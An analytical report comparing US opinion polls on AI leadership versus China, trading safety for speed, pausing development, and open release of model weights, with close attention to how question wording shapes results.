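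Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think the country is losing or gaining ground in science* reports that in October 2025 both Democrats and Republicans thought it important for the United States to be a world leader in science as a whole. The 20-point party gap on AI therefore probably reflects what Democrats think of AI, or of the president promoting it, more than indifference to American leadership.

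### Rivalry with China, or the technology itself?

To find out why people want the United States to lead, RAND also asked how concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI. The answers were almost identical to those about American leadership, with 38% giving a 10 and 72% giving at least a 6. RAND then compared people by how familiar they said they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and self-driving cars. Among people of the same sex, age and education, those more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important but were not noticeably more or less worried about China.

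RAND concluded that many Americans want the United States to lead in AI because of the opportunities it offers, whereas their worry about a Chinese lead comes from their wider view of China. The conclusion about China is persuasive, because if people feared what China could do with AI in particular, their worry would probably vary with how well they know the technology. The conclusion about opportunities is weaker, because RAND did not ask people for their reasons. Those who say they are familiar with AI may just be enthusiasts who would call almost anything about it important.

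Worry about China is also only loosely connected to what people do. RAND points out that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults say they use TikTok. However, the people who downloaded DeepSeek may not have been the ones who worry about China.

Americans can want the United States to lead in AI and still want it to work with other countries. When Gallup asked how the country should develop AI, 42% preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% preferred a smaller group of close allies and 14% wanted the United States to work independently. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to prefer the broad coalition (58% to 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work independently.

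### Who do Americans think is ahead?

In Pew's June 2026 survey, 36% said China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% called the two about equal and 33% were not sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43% to 30%), as were women compared with men (41% to 31%). But Democrats and women are also less likely to think American leadership very important. If alarm about falling behind were the main reason people want the United States to lead, the groups more likely to see China ahead should also care more about leading, although patterns across groups may not hold for individuals.

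Public First asked Americans a similar question at about the same time and got nearly the opposite answer. Wilkins reports in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* that 51% of Americans in the poll, which covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, said the United States was leading, 24% said China was and 25% didn't know. Wilkins took this to mean that nearly half of Americans were "down on" their country's AI, but about half of them said they didn't know which country was leading.

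| Survey | Compared with | US ahead | About equal | US behind | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), April–May 2025 | Other countries | 12% | 34% | 22% | 32% |
| Wilkins (Public First), published June 2026 | China | 51% | n/a | 24% | 25% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | China | 12% | 18% | 36% | 33% |

The lack of an "about equal" option in Public First's published answers can't explain the difference between the two surveys. Removing an option should raise both countries' shares, but China's share was 12 points lower in Public First's survey than in Pew's. Even if everyone who told Pew that the countries were about equal had picked the United States, its share would have reached only 30%. It is also unlikely that the difference arose because Public First reached more people who use AI, since only 16% of chatbot users in Pew's survey put the United States first.

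The wording may explain more. Public First asked about "capability and innovation", according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, and "innovation" may bring Silicon Valley to mind. Pew asked which country was "more advanced". It would still be surprising if such a small difference reversed the result, unless many people have no settled view and are swayed by the wording. Gallup's figures resemble Pew's, even though Gallup asked more about direction than position, with the options of moving ahead, keeping pace or falling behind. A third of respondents were unsure in both surveys, so it seems safest to conclude that few Americans are confident their country leads, and to give little weight to the 51%.

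The United States is ahead on the usual measures, but not by much. The best American models lead the best Chinese ones by a few percentage points on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited by The Next Web. Trump was exaggerating that June when he said "we are leading China by a lot." The more common belief, that China is ahead, is also wrong if "advanced" means having the best models, though some respondents may have been thinking of robots and factories.

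### How perceptions compare with 2018

Some Americans doubted that the United States led in AI even before ChatGPT was released. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, had YouGov survey 2,000 adults from 6 to 14 June 2018, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary*. Each respondent rated either the United States or China in AI research and development, compared with other industrialised countries. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that, of those asked about the United States, 10% rated its research the best in the world and 36% above average, a total of 46%. For China, the figures were 7% and 45%, a total of 52%.

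Americans underrated both the United States and China in AI, especially the United States. Zhang and Dafoe noted that 34% of the people presenting papers at a leading AI conference in 2017 had an American affiliation and 23% had a Chinese one, and that the United States had 42% of the world's AI companies while China had 23%. The public also tends to be modest about American research in general. In an earlier Pew survey, only 15% of the public called the country's scientific achievements the best in the world, compared with 45% of the scientists surveyed.

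Brookings, a Washington research institute, surveyed 1,535 adult internet users in May 2018 and found concern that the United States would fall behind China in AI. According to a summary by the Center for the Governance of AI, respondents expected China to draw level with the United States within ten years.

The six-point gap in the 2018 ratings and the three-to-one margin that Pew found in 2026 come from question formats too different to show a steep decline in confidence. If everybody in 2018 had thought both countries above average and China slightly better, the ratings would have been identical, yet a direct comparison would have favoured China unanimously. Confidence may well have fallen since, given the attention that cheap and capable Chinese models received in 2025, but no pollster appears to have asked the same question at both dates. The 2018 surveys do show that Americans did not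 feel securely ahead even before DeepSeek arrived.

Gallup's 2025 survey found that only 15% were confident the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) contrasts this with a 1965 Gallup poll in which nearly half of Americans felt the country was ahead of Russia in space. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1965 figure describes how people saw the race at the time, while the 2025 figure is a forecast.

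### Competition among other priorities

Industry polls tend to show more enthusiasm for competing, partly because of their questions. In December 2024 Axios reported that most Americans saw AI as a good way to stay globally competitive. Its source was a Morning Consult (2024) survey of 4,005 adults, conducted from 21 to 24 November for the trade association TechNet. In that survey, 62% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country's ability to compete with others and 17% expected a negative one. Fewer (52%) expected a positive effect on the economy. These are beliefs about what AI will do, and a person could hold them without caring whether the United States comes first.

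TechNet's later polls asked voters about their worries rather than their beliefs. TechNet's *New Poll* (2025) reports that 70% of voters were concerned that China could win the race on AI. A second TechNet release that year reports that almost 70% were concerned that other countries were moving faster, "potentially threatening America's long-term global security". If voters heard those last words, the question gave them a reason to worry that Pew's and Gallup's questions did not. Groups without TechNet's interests have also found majorities for staying ahead. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, and its *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most of them supported both keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. As the title suggests, the same voters answered differently when asked to weigh that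 lead against safety.

AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 about goals for the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 called human control and protecting workers extremely or very important, and most also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth. About half gave high ratings to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer did so for competing with other countries such as China, the lowest share for any goal the Associated Press described.

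Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to human control, workers and innovation. Republicans were more likely to rate competition and economic growth highly, and Democrats to rate the environment highly.

Respondents could rate every goal highly without having to choose between them, which makes the low rating for competition more informative. Half the public did not call it even "very important", a result close to Pew's 43%. This also weakens RAND's claim that Americans appear to regard winning the race as "a top national priority", because RAND had not asked about any other priority. However, AP-NORC asked about the government's priorities, and someone who wants the United States to lead might think that this is the companies' job and that the government should focus on workers and safety.

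Separate ratings can't show how people would choose between two goals they both value. If 80% rate human control highly and 45% rate competition highly, then between 25% and 45% rate both highly. Their ratings don't show whether they would give up some of America's lead to keep AI under control or accept more risk to stay ahead.

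## Would Americans slow AI down if it meant falling behind China?

When pollsters make Americans choose between safety and speed in AI, more choose safety in every poll below, by margins ranging from six to 77 points. Much of that variation seems to depend on what the pollster says the country would give up for safety, since few Americans object to slower progress but many more object to losing the lead.

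In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage potential risks to the country, and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about 8 in 10 chose the careful approach and 2 in 10 the rapid one. Nine months later, Public First gave adults a harder choice in the Politico poll that also asked about human survival. In that poll, 43% said it would be acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in AI if that was needed to make the systems safer, while 37% would accept the risk to keep the lead.

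The Politico figures appear in Sputnik's *大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by a Russian state news agency. The wording here is therefore translated back into English and may differ from what respondents read, but it matches Politico's own description. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico as finding people "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind".

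Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026 and mentioned China by name. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result, but it gives no percentages and does not describe the alternative. *Trump and AI* (2026), which reports results from 1,007 likely voters and names no sponsor, has the simplest question, asking only whether people prioritise safety or innovation. The oldest questions in the table come from a June 2024 poll of 1,040 people by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which gave the results to TIME.

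| Poll | Population | Cautious option | Option for speed or leadership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME (AIPI), June 2024 | Voters | "Taking a careful controlled approach" by preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use | Moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI" | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach |
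| TIME (AIPI), June 2024 | Voters | Use the US advantage to stop any country building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50% to 23% |
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), April–May 2025 | Adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules | 80% to 9%, 11% unsure |
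| Balara (Fox News), December 2025 | Registered voters | A careful approach, to manage potential risks | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Swartz (Change Research), April 2026 | Registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead may go to China | n/a | Majority for stricter rules |
| Sputnik (Politico), September 2026 | Adults | Accept falling behind other countries, if safer systems require it | Accept the risk, to keep the US lead | 43% to 37% |
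| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Likely voters | Safety | Innovation | 76% to 12%, 11% unsure |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | Oppose the requirement | 86% to 9% |

### The price of caution

The Fox News question mentioned no downside to the careful approach. Voters had to infer from the other option that being careful might let China get ahead, and some probably didn't. *Trump and AI* mentioned no downside to either option.

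Gallup and Quinnipiac did mention a drawback, slower development, and their respondents accepted it by very large margins. But the US could develop AI more slowly without falling behind. Since 79% of Gallup's respondents also called American leadership important, at least 59% must have wanted both the lead and the rules. Some of them would presumably give up the lead if they had to. Others may think the country can slow down a little and stay in front, and many may not have connected the two answers at all. Gallup's question also paired faster development with fewer rules on data security, which would make speed less appealing to people who have had their card details stolen.

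Politico and Change Research both asked people to weigh caution against keeping the lead itself. Change Research found a majority for caution, while Politico found only 43%. However, Swartz describes Change Research's voters as "forced to choose", whereas a fifth of Politico's respondents took neither side. Among the Politico respondents who took a side, 54% accepted falling behind. The two polls may therefore agree quite closely, though Swartz's "majority" could be any figure above 50%.

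Mentioning China doesn't seem to be enough to turn people against caution. Fox News mentioned it and found a large majority for caution, while Politico apparently referred only to "other countries" and got the closest result. But mentioning China may change who favours caution. In December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose Fox's careful approach. In May 2026, Fox asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first. The overall split was almost the same as in December, at 80% to 19%, but older voters were now the more cautious group. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 88% of the oldest voters chose protecting the public, against 66% of the youngest. Pew found that older Americans care much more about US leadership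 in AI, so a plausible explanation is that some of them favour caution until a question mentions a rival country.

The word "careful" probably affected the answers too. Few people will tell a pollster that they are against being careful, and Fox offered no option for voters who wanted the country to be both careful and ahead of China. AIPI's 2024 version made the careful option even more attractive by saying it would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which gave voters hostile to China good reason to pick it. TIME presented the result as scepticism about racing China, but it could equally reflect a wish to keep such tools from China.

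AIPI's other 2024 question has a similar problem. Its cautious option, which won by 50% to 23%, had the United States using its advantage to stop *any* country from building a powerful AI system. If the United States could enforce such a ban, it would not have fallen behind. The result suggests that voters preferred controls to racing ahead, but it is little evidence of whether they would have given up the lead to get them.

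How the polls treated undecided people explains only a little of the spread. Almost all of Fox's respondents picked a side, while about 20% of Politico's did not. Among respondents who picked a side, the cautious share is 91% for Quinnipiac, 90% for Gallup, 86% for *Trump and AI*, still about 80% for Fox, and 54% for Politico. Excluding the others narrows the gap between the highest and lowest shares from 43 points to 37.

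Changes in opinion over time can't explain the spread in results either, because Quinnipiac, Politico and *Trump and AI* all published or collected their results in September 2026, and the last two interviewed people within days of each other. Americans are probably quite willing to slow AI down for safety but divided about doing so if it means losing the lead.

Comparing these polls cannot prove that reading, because the questions differ in several ways. Quinnipiac asked about a requirement on AI companies, whose leaders most of its respondents distrusted, so part of the 86% may reflect that distrust. It also used a support/oppose question, a format that encourages agreement, while Politico asked people to choose between two risks. The samples differ as well. Only an experiment that changes one phrase at a time within a single survey could separate these effects.

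### Party differences

Democrats and Republicans give similar answers when safety would mean slower AI development. In Gallup's survey, 88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents would keep the rules. In *Trump and AI*, 80% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. The AI Policy Institute reports that its June 2026 survey found majorities in both parties for mandatory safety standards over a deregulatory approach.

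The parties seem to move apart when the lead is at stake. Swartz reports a clear partisan difference in April 2026, with Republicans more opposed to regulation. More Republicans still supported it than opposed it, even when the lead was at risk, but Swartz's wording suggests that supporters were less than a majority. In March 2025, Change Research had found majorities in every party for stricter rules, even if they made American companies less competitive globally. That sounds milder than losing the lead to China, so Republicans may have changed their minds or reacted to the harsher wording. According to Goddard, Politico also singled out Trump voters as especially keen to keep the lead, which fits the party gap Pew found on the importance of leading.

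### The case for reading the polls as support for the lead

Swartz notes that Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, share President Trump's worry that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. People who agree with them can find support in these polls.

People who warn about falling behind China can point out that the questions with the most lopsided results don't mention that possibility. When Politico included it, support for caution fell to 43%, and 37% of adults were willing to run the risk. The poll also came soon after the September warnings, which should have increased support for caution, so 43% may be higher than usual.

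Pollsters who ask directly about the US lead in AI also find that people want it. Even the Future of Life Institute (FLI) found some sympathy for competing. Its October 2025 survey, conducted by Bryson Gillette, asked people to judge possible reasons for developing "expert-level" AI, meaning systems that match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks. Sixty percent said competing with other countries was a good reason, and 17% said it was a bad one.

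Most Americans also didn't think the government was promoting AI too much, at least in late 2025. In a poll of adults conducted from 17 to 19 December, CBS News (2025) found that 45% thought the Trump administration was focusing too much on promoting AI development, while 55% thought the amount was about right (43%) or not enough (12%).

This is strong evidence against reading an 80% figure as permission to let China win, but much weaker evidence that Americans want to race. No option for speed or leadership in the table above got more than 37%, and in FLI's survey competition ranked sixth out of seven reasons for developing expert-level AI, far behind curing diseases (83%). The CBS question compared the government's effort with what people thought appropriate, so someone could answer "about right" and still want strict rules.

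People on both sides may also reject the trade-off in the question. Pollsters can ask respondents to suppose that safety would mean losing the country's lead, but can't make them believe it. Someone who thinks good safety rules would help American companies by making their products more trustworthy can pick safety without feeling any loss. Someone who thinks talk of catastrophe is hype can pick the lead without feeling they have accepted much danger.

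### Is AI moving too fast?

In 2026, three pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI development without stating a trade-off. In each poll, a clear majority said AI was developing too fast.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports results from February. YouGov (2026) polled Americans for *The Economist* from 9 to 11 May, and AP-NORC polled them in late September, after the industry warnings.

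| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Democrats saying too fast | Republicans saying too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | n/a | n/a |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | n/a | 77% | 68% |
| Ortutay and Sanders and Labow (AP-NORC), September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | n/a | 76% | 54% |

Pew's figure, 63%, is the lowest, but only Pew reported people who weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, 75% said AI was advancing too quickly. So there is no sign here that the September warnings persuaded more people of this. The share may already have been so high that few people were left to persuade.

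In the AP-NORC poll, 8% said AI development was too slow, four times the share in the other polls. AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S.", which may have led a few people to compare it with progress in China.

Democrats gave YouGov and AP-NORC almost identical answers, but the Republican figure was 14 points lower in AP-NORC's poll. A difference caused only by the pollsters' methods would probably appear among Democrats too. Republicans may have become less worried about the pace over the summer, or some may have followed the president when he spoke out against slowing down in September. Two polls from different firms are weak evidence for either explanation.

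The gap between the parties may have been smaller, or even reversed, when a Democrat was president. In polling before mid-2024, AIPI found that 80% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats wanted US policy to prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman abilities, according to TIME. People may be more willing to have the government restrain AI, or more inclined to think AI is out of control, when the other party is in charge. But AIPI asked about policy rather than pace, so this is only a rough comparison.

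### Slowing, pausing and stopping

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which of four positions on what American AI companies should do came closest to their own view. The most popular, chosen by 47%, was that the companies should slow down. Another 30% thought they should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". The remaining 23% chose one of the other two positions or gave no opinion.

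So 77% wanted the companies to do less than they were doing, but slowing was considerably more popular than stopping. CBS News likewise reported from its September poll that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. AIPI had found that 82% preferred slowing AI down to account for the risk of an accidental catastrophe, while 8% wanted to speed it up, but its director, Daniel Colson, told TIME in 2024 that people did not see stopping as an option. He thought they wanted "some third way" between a halt and giving the industry free rein.

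A halt looks more popular in other polls. Sputnik reports that in Politico's September poll, 48% agreed with pausing development of more advanced AI because existing systems are already advanced enough, while 31% thought development should continue because of the benefits AI can bring. In FLI's survey a year earlier, just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

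The conditions for ending the halt can't explain why support was so much lower in Quinnipiac's poll (30%) than in FLI's. Quinnipiac's halt would last until safety "can be evaluated", which might take months, while FLI's would last until safety had been *proven*, which might take forever. If people were weighing those terms, Quinnipiac's halt should have been more popular.

The polls' different answer options are a better explanation. Quinnipiac made people pick one position, and many who would have accepted a halt probably preferred slowing down. Politico offered a pause or continued development, with nothing in between, so people who wanted a slowdown had to choose one or the other. FLI had people rate each approach separately, and nearly three quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must therefore have supported both an immediate pause and slower development.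 They may have wanted one after the other, or they may have approved of anything that sounded cautious.

Some of FLI's respondents even supported approaches that are hard to combine. Bryson Gillette reports that 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, but that heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in the same group, so some of them must have supported both. It seems safest to say that about three in ten Americans prefer a halt to a slowdown, and that a larger number, possibly a majority, would accept a halt.

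A permanent ban has less support, and how much depends on the kind of AI. FLI found that 30% thought superhuman AI, meaning systems that far exceed the best human performance at almost every mental task, should never exist. In total, 64% thought either that it should never exist or that it should be allowed only once people have confirmed that they can control it and make it safe. The equivalent total for expert-level AI was 56%. Few people were happy with development under current conditions in either case, though Bryson Gillette's figures for expert-level AI conflict, with just under 10% in its summary and 17% in its detailed breakdown.

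The same people answered both of Politico's questions over the same three days, so comparing the results gives a more direct look at how much the prospect of falling behind matters to them. They favored a pause by 17 points, but favored accepting that the country might fall behind in order to make AI safer by only six. A pause is surely the more drastic step, and if American companies paused alone, their foreign rivals would have time to catch up. Its greater popularity suggests that some people hadn't considered that consequence until they were asked about it in the other question. But the pause question also included the claim that AI was already advanced enough, which may have won over some people who saw no need for more advanced AI.

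### The race between companies

Americans can dislike the race between AI companies and still care about the one between countries. They might want OpenAI and Anthropic to stop hurrying to beat each other, for example, but hope that both stay ahead of their Chinese competitors.

Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports on that year's Axios Harris survey, which asked about companies and didn't mention countries. In the survey, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to move quickly and reach breakthroughs sooner, even if they made mistakes. As with Fox's "careful" option, the slower option is much easier to defend. People generally want companies to get things right, and the question didn't specify which breakthroughs might be delayed. Support for going slowly might have been lower if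 the survey had mentioned delays to cancer treatments rather than chatbots.

Baby boomers, the oldest group, were the most likely to prefer the slow approach (91%), followed by Generation X (77%), Generation Z (74%) and millennials (63%). Older voters were also more cautious when Fox asked about the public interest and innovation, but less cautious when it asked about China. The result adds some support to the idea that older people's caution weakens when a foreign rival is involved.

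We can't assume the 77% applies to competition with China. If one company slows down, its American rivals can take its place and the country loses little. If all the American companies slow down together, as Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September 2026, Chinese companies could close the gap unless they slow down too. A person could reasonably want one company to slow down but oppose a slowdown across the whole American industry.

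People who want companies to slow down don't necessarily want the government to make them do it. In Fox's December 2025 poll, 28% thought the technology industry should oversee AI, while 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In May 2026, when Fox let people assign responsibility to more than one body, 54% gave a great deal of it to the industry and 51% to the federal government. The support for the industry is a little surprising given how few adults trust AI companies' leaders. Perhaps some people meant that companies ought to fix the problems they cause, without expecting that they will.

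Vigers and Lall report that 53% of Gallup's respondents thought companies should work together on a shared set of rules, and 54% thought the government should write rules for them. Only 16% thought each company should be allowed to set its own. Shared rules would reduce the pressure to cut corners, since no company would lose ground to a less careful rival by following them.

### Acting with other countries or alone

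If China also agreed to slow down, the United States could do so without falling behind, and much of the trade-off would disappear. None of the trade-off questions above offered respondents that option, so they don't measure how many of the 37% who chose the lead in Politico's poll would accept a joint slowdown.

Fox News came closest to asking this in May 2026, when it asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. Voters split almost evenly, 51% for coordinating and 49% for acting independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate, about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted to act independently, and independents split 50% to 50%. Balara reports that age made less difference. Voters aged 65 and over favoured coordinating by 54% to 45%, while those under 30 split 49% to 50%.

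A year earlier, Gallup had found far less support for acting alone, even among Republicans. The questions differ enough to explain much of the gap, though Republicans could also have turned against cooperation in the meantime. Gallup specified allies and friendly countries, whereas Fox's "other countries" could include China. Gallup also asked about building the technology, where partners bring money and talent. Fox asked about coordinating on regulation, which may sound more like giving foreigners a say in American law, an idea many Republicans dislike whatever the subject.

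Some Americans would nevertheless give international bodies a considerable role. When FLI asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations were the most popular choice, ahead of national regulators, according to Bryson Gillette. The companies building the technology came fourth. This doesn't contradict Fox's even split, because scientists may seem more neutral than foreign governments. FLI did not ask whether people would still defer to such a body if it told the United States to slow down and China ignored it.

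## Do Americans think companies should release powerful models for anyone to download?

When a company publishes a model's weights, people in every country can download them, so open release raises both worries behind the trade-off questions, losing ground to China and losing control of dangerous systems. Pollsters have rarely asked about it. The clearest results come from two surveys by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), in 2023 and 2024. Both found that more voters opposed open release of powerful models than supported it, and that about three in ten took no side.

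### What release does, and why people disagree about it

American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* describes a range of AI models, from closed ones, which the developer controls, to fully open-source ones, whose components anyone can download. Open-weight models are in between. Retraining a released model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less computing power than building it did. If the developer later discovers that the model helps people make weapons, it can publish a safer version, but it can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

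Supporters of open release made their case in a public letter dated 24 July 2026. The version in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and IBM. It argues that startups and universities can build on advanced models without paying to train their own, that competition lowers prices and stops a few companies from keeping most of the gains, that customers who hold the weights keep control of their data, and that outside researchers can look for flaws. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) attributes the recent growth of open models mainly to lower costs, a narrowing gap in performance and the desire for control.

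The letter concedes that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control". But it argues that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail or leak without outsiders noticing.

Carnegie Endowment (2024) summarises the opposing side's warnings that open models can empower bad actors, make misuse harder to detect or stop, and increase the risk that humans eventually lose control of AI. The letter's point about defenders is reasonable for abilities that are already widespread, but weaker for a model with a new ability to attack, because open release gives the model to attackers and defenders on the same day. Anthropic could give Claude Mythos to vetted defenders first only because it had not released the weights.

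More than 250 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic, signed the later version of the letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Signing required little of these companies, because signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" but don't commit to releasing a model themselves. The letter cites no polling.

### "Two to one against" or "less than half against"

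In an online YouGov survey of 1,118 voters for AIPI from 2 to 6 September 2023, 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it, according to AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. Voters read brief arguments before choosing, and the supporting answer was "we should open source powerful AI models", according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls last updated in January 2024.

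AIPI's headline correctly gave a margin of two to one, with 47% of voters opposed to open release and 23% in favor. A supporter of open release could say just as correctly that less than half of voters were opposed. Both descriptions leave out the 30% who took neither side. Excluding them gives a split of 67% to 33%, but applying that split to all voters assumes that the undecided would have divided the same way if pressed.

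Opposition was clearly more common than support, and given the published margin of error of ±3.2 points, it may even have been the majority view. Opponents needed only about one in ten of the undecided voters to reach a majority, while supporters needed nine in ten.

Opposition to open-sourcing was still lower than another result from the same survey would suggest. AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 65% thought keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors mattered more than providing its benefits to everyone, while 22% thought the reverse. At least 18% of voters therefore put bad actors first but did not oppose open-sourcing. Some may have thought the benefits of release outweighed the danger, but more probably, many didn't connect open-sourcing with bad actors.

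### The missing word

In a note on its results, AIPI said it had simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision" because open-sourcing a model typically means publishing its weights, and most respondents probably wouldn't know what weights are.

The question's wording may have had more than a slight effect on the answers. People who know the phrase "open source" from software may support release because they think of a free web browser, while people who have never met the phrase must rely on what the pollster tells them. If the question doesn't mention weights, neither group is likely to realise that the developer can't reverse a release or that users can remove the safeguards. Adding those facts would probably increase opposition, while adding that released models are cheaper to use and easier for researchers to inspect would probably increase support. The 2023 result doesn't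 show which omission mattered more.

AIPI could have kept the word and explained it, as the polling company Ipsos did in July 2023 when it asked about companies protecting "model weights, the most important part of an AI system". AI Impacts lists the result as 72% in support and 16% opposed. Only 12% took no side, but this doesn't show that people understood the term, because it is easy to favour protecting the most important part of something without knowing what it is.

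### The questions of 2024

AIPI asked about open release again in a survey of 1,053 people dated 3 May. 56% said "we should not open source powerful AI models", 15% said we should and 29% didn't know. The results don't include the year, but it must be 2024, because AIPI's first poll was in July 2023 and the questionnaire refers to the Biden administration's recent controls on chip exports.

AIPI defined open source models for respondents as ones "where the code is public, so anyone can use and alter them". This simplification is common, and TIME also described open-source AI as the release of "source code". But code is different from weights, and if a company published all its code but kept the weights private, nobody outside the company could run the trained model. *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which argues for more openness, lists open code separately from transparency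 about weights.

The question then told respondents that supporters say open source "democratizes AI" by spreading its power and benefits instead of leaving them with a few entities. Opponents, it said, argue that the models are becoming dangerous and that bad actors could use them to "build biological weapons, spread propaganda and more". Each is a fair summary of something people on that side believe, but a biological weapon is much easier to picture than a concentration of power, which probably raised opposition to open release. If AIPI asked its questions in the published order, respondents had also just read, in a question about exports, that terrorists could use American models in cyber and biological attacks, which probably raised opposition further.

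Opposition was nine points higher than in September 2023, support was eight points lower, and the share without an opinion hardly changed. The shifts in opposition and support are slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but they don't establish a trend, because the 2023 sample came from YouGov and the 2024 one from unnamed web panels. AIPI may also have changed the arguments.

Republicans opposed release by 74% to 5%, compared with 48% to 25% among Democrats and 48% to 15% among independents. The gap is too wide to be chance alone, but the Republicans in this sample were unusually alarmed about AI in general. 71% of them agreed that they felt afraid of it, compared with 46% of Democrats. The sample was also less precise than its size suggests, since its published margin of ±4.9 points is about what 400 random interviews would give, or perhaps 130 for each party.

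The June 2024 poll that AIPI shared with TIME also covered open release. TIME wrote that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of the view that companies should be allowed to release their powerful models, but gave no percentage. The word "allowed" matters because someone can think a company would be wrong to release a model and still not want the government to forbid it. AIPI's earlier question, "Should we open source powerful AI models?", doesn't separate the two views, and "we" could mean companies, the government or the country.

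A month later, AIPI tested a conservative argument for open release. JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, had promoted open source as a remedy for political bias in AI. The Politico newsletter *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson 2024) reports that only 31% of Trump voters agreed. Voters as a whole also preferred, by 43 points, more secure models that would keep advanced AI from China over less secure ones that might protect free speech. Robertson took this as a sign that few people accept the free-speech argument for open source.

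That conclusion goes too far, because the second question associated one side with security and protection from China and described the other side's models as less secure. Supporters of open release dispute that description, so some of them could have rejected the option without changing their minds about release. The 31% is also much higher than the 5% of Republicans who had supported open-sourcing powerful models in May. Trump voters and Republicans are not quite the same group, and people can agree that open source would reduce bias without wanting the most powerful models released. Still, the gap suggests that Republican opinion could depend a good deal on which argument people hear, and perhaps on who makes it.

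| Poll | What the question was about | For release | Against | No side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, September 2023 | Whether "we should open source powerful AI models" | 23% | 47% | 30% |
| AIPI, May 2024 | The same, after a definition and an argument from each side | 15% | 56% | 29% |
| TIME (AIPI), June 2024 | Whether companies should be allowed to release powerful models' source code | n/a | "Broadly skeptical" | n/a |
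| Robertson (AIPI), July 2024 | Less secure models that might protect free speech, or more secure ones that keep advanced AI from China | 43 points behind | 43 points ahead | n/a |
| Robertson (AIPI), July 2024, Trump voters only | Whether open source is a remedy for political bias in AI | 31% | n/a | n/a |

### No newer question

No pollster appears to have asked Americans directly about open release in 2025 or 2026, and no survey using a probability panel appears ever to have included the question. Companies that favour release may have paid for their own polls, but any such polls don't seem to have become part of the public debate.

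Even AIPI now seems to focus on other subjects. In its survey of 19 to 21 January 2025, AIPI mentioned open source only as an objection to banning the export of powerful models (AIPI, 2025). The 35 questions in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), from June 2026, include several about testing models before release but none about publishing weights.

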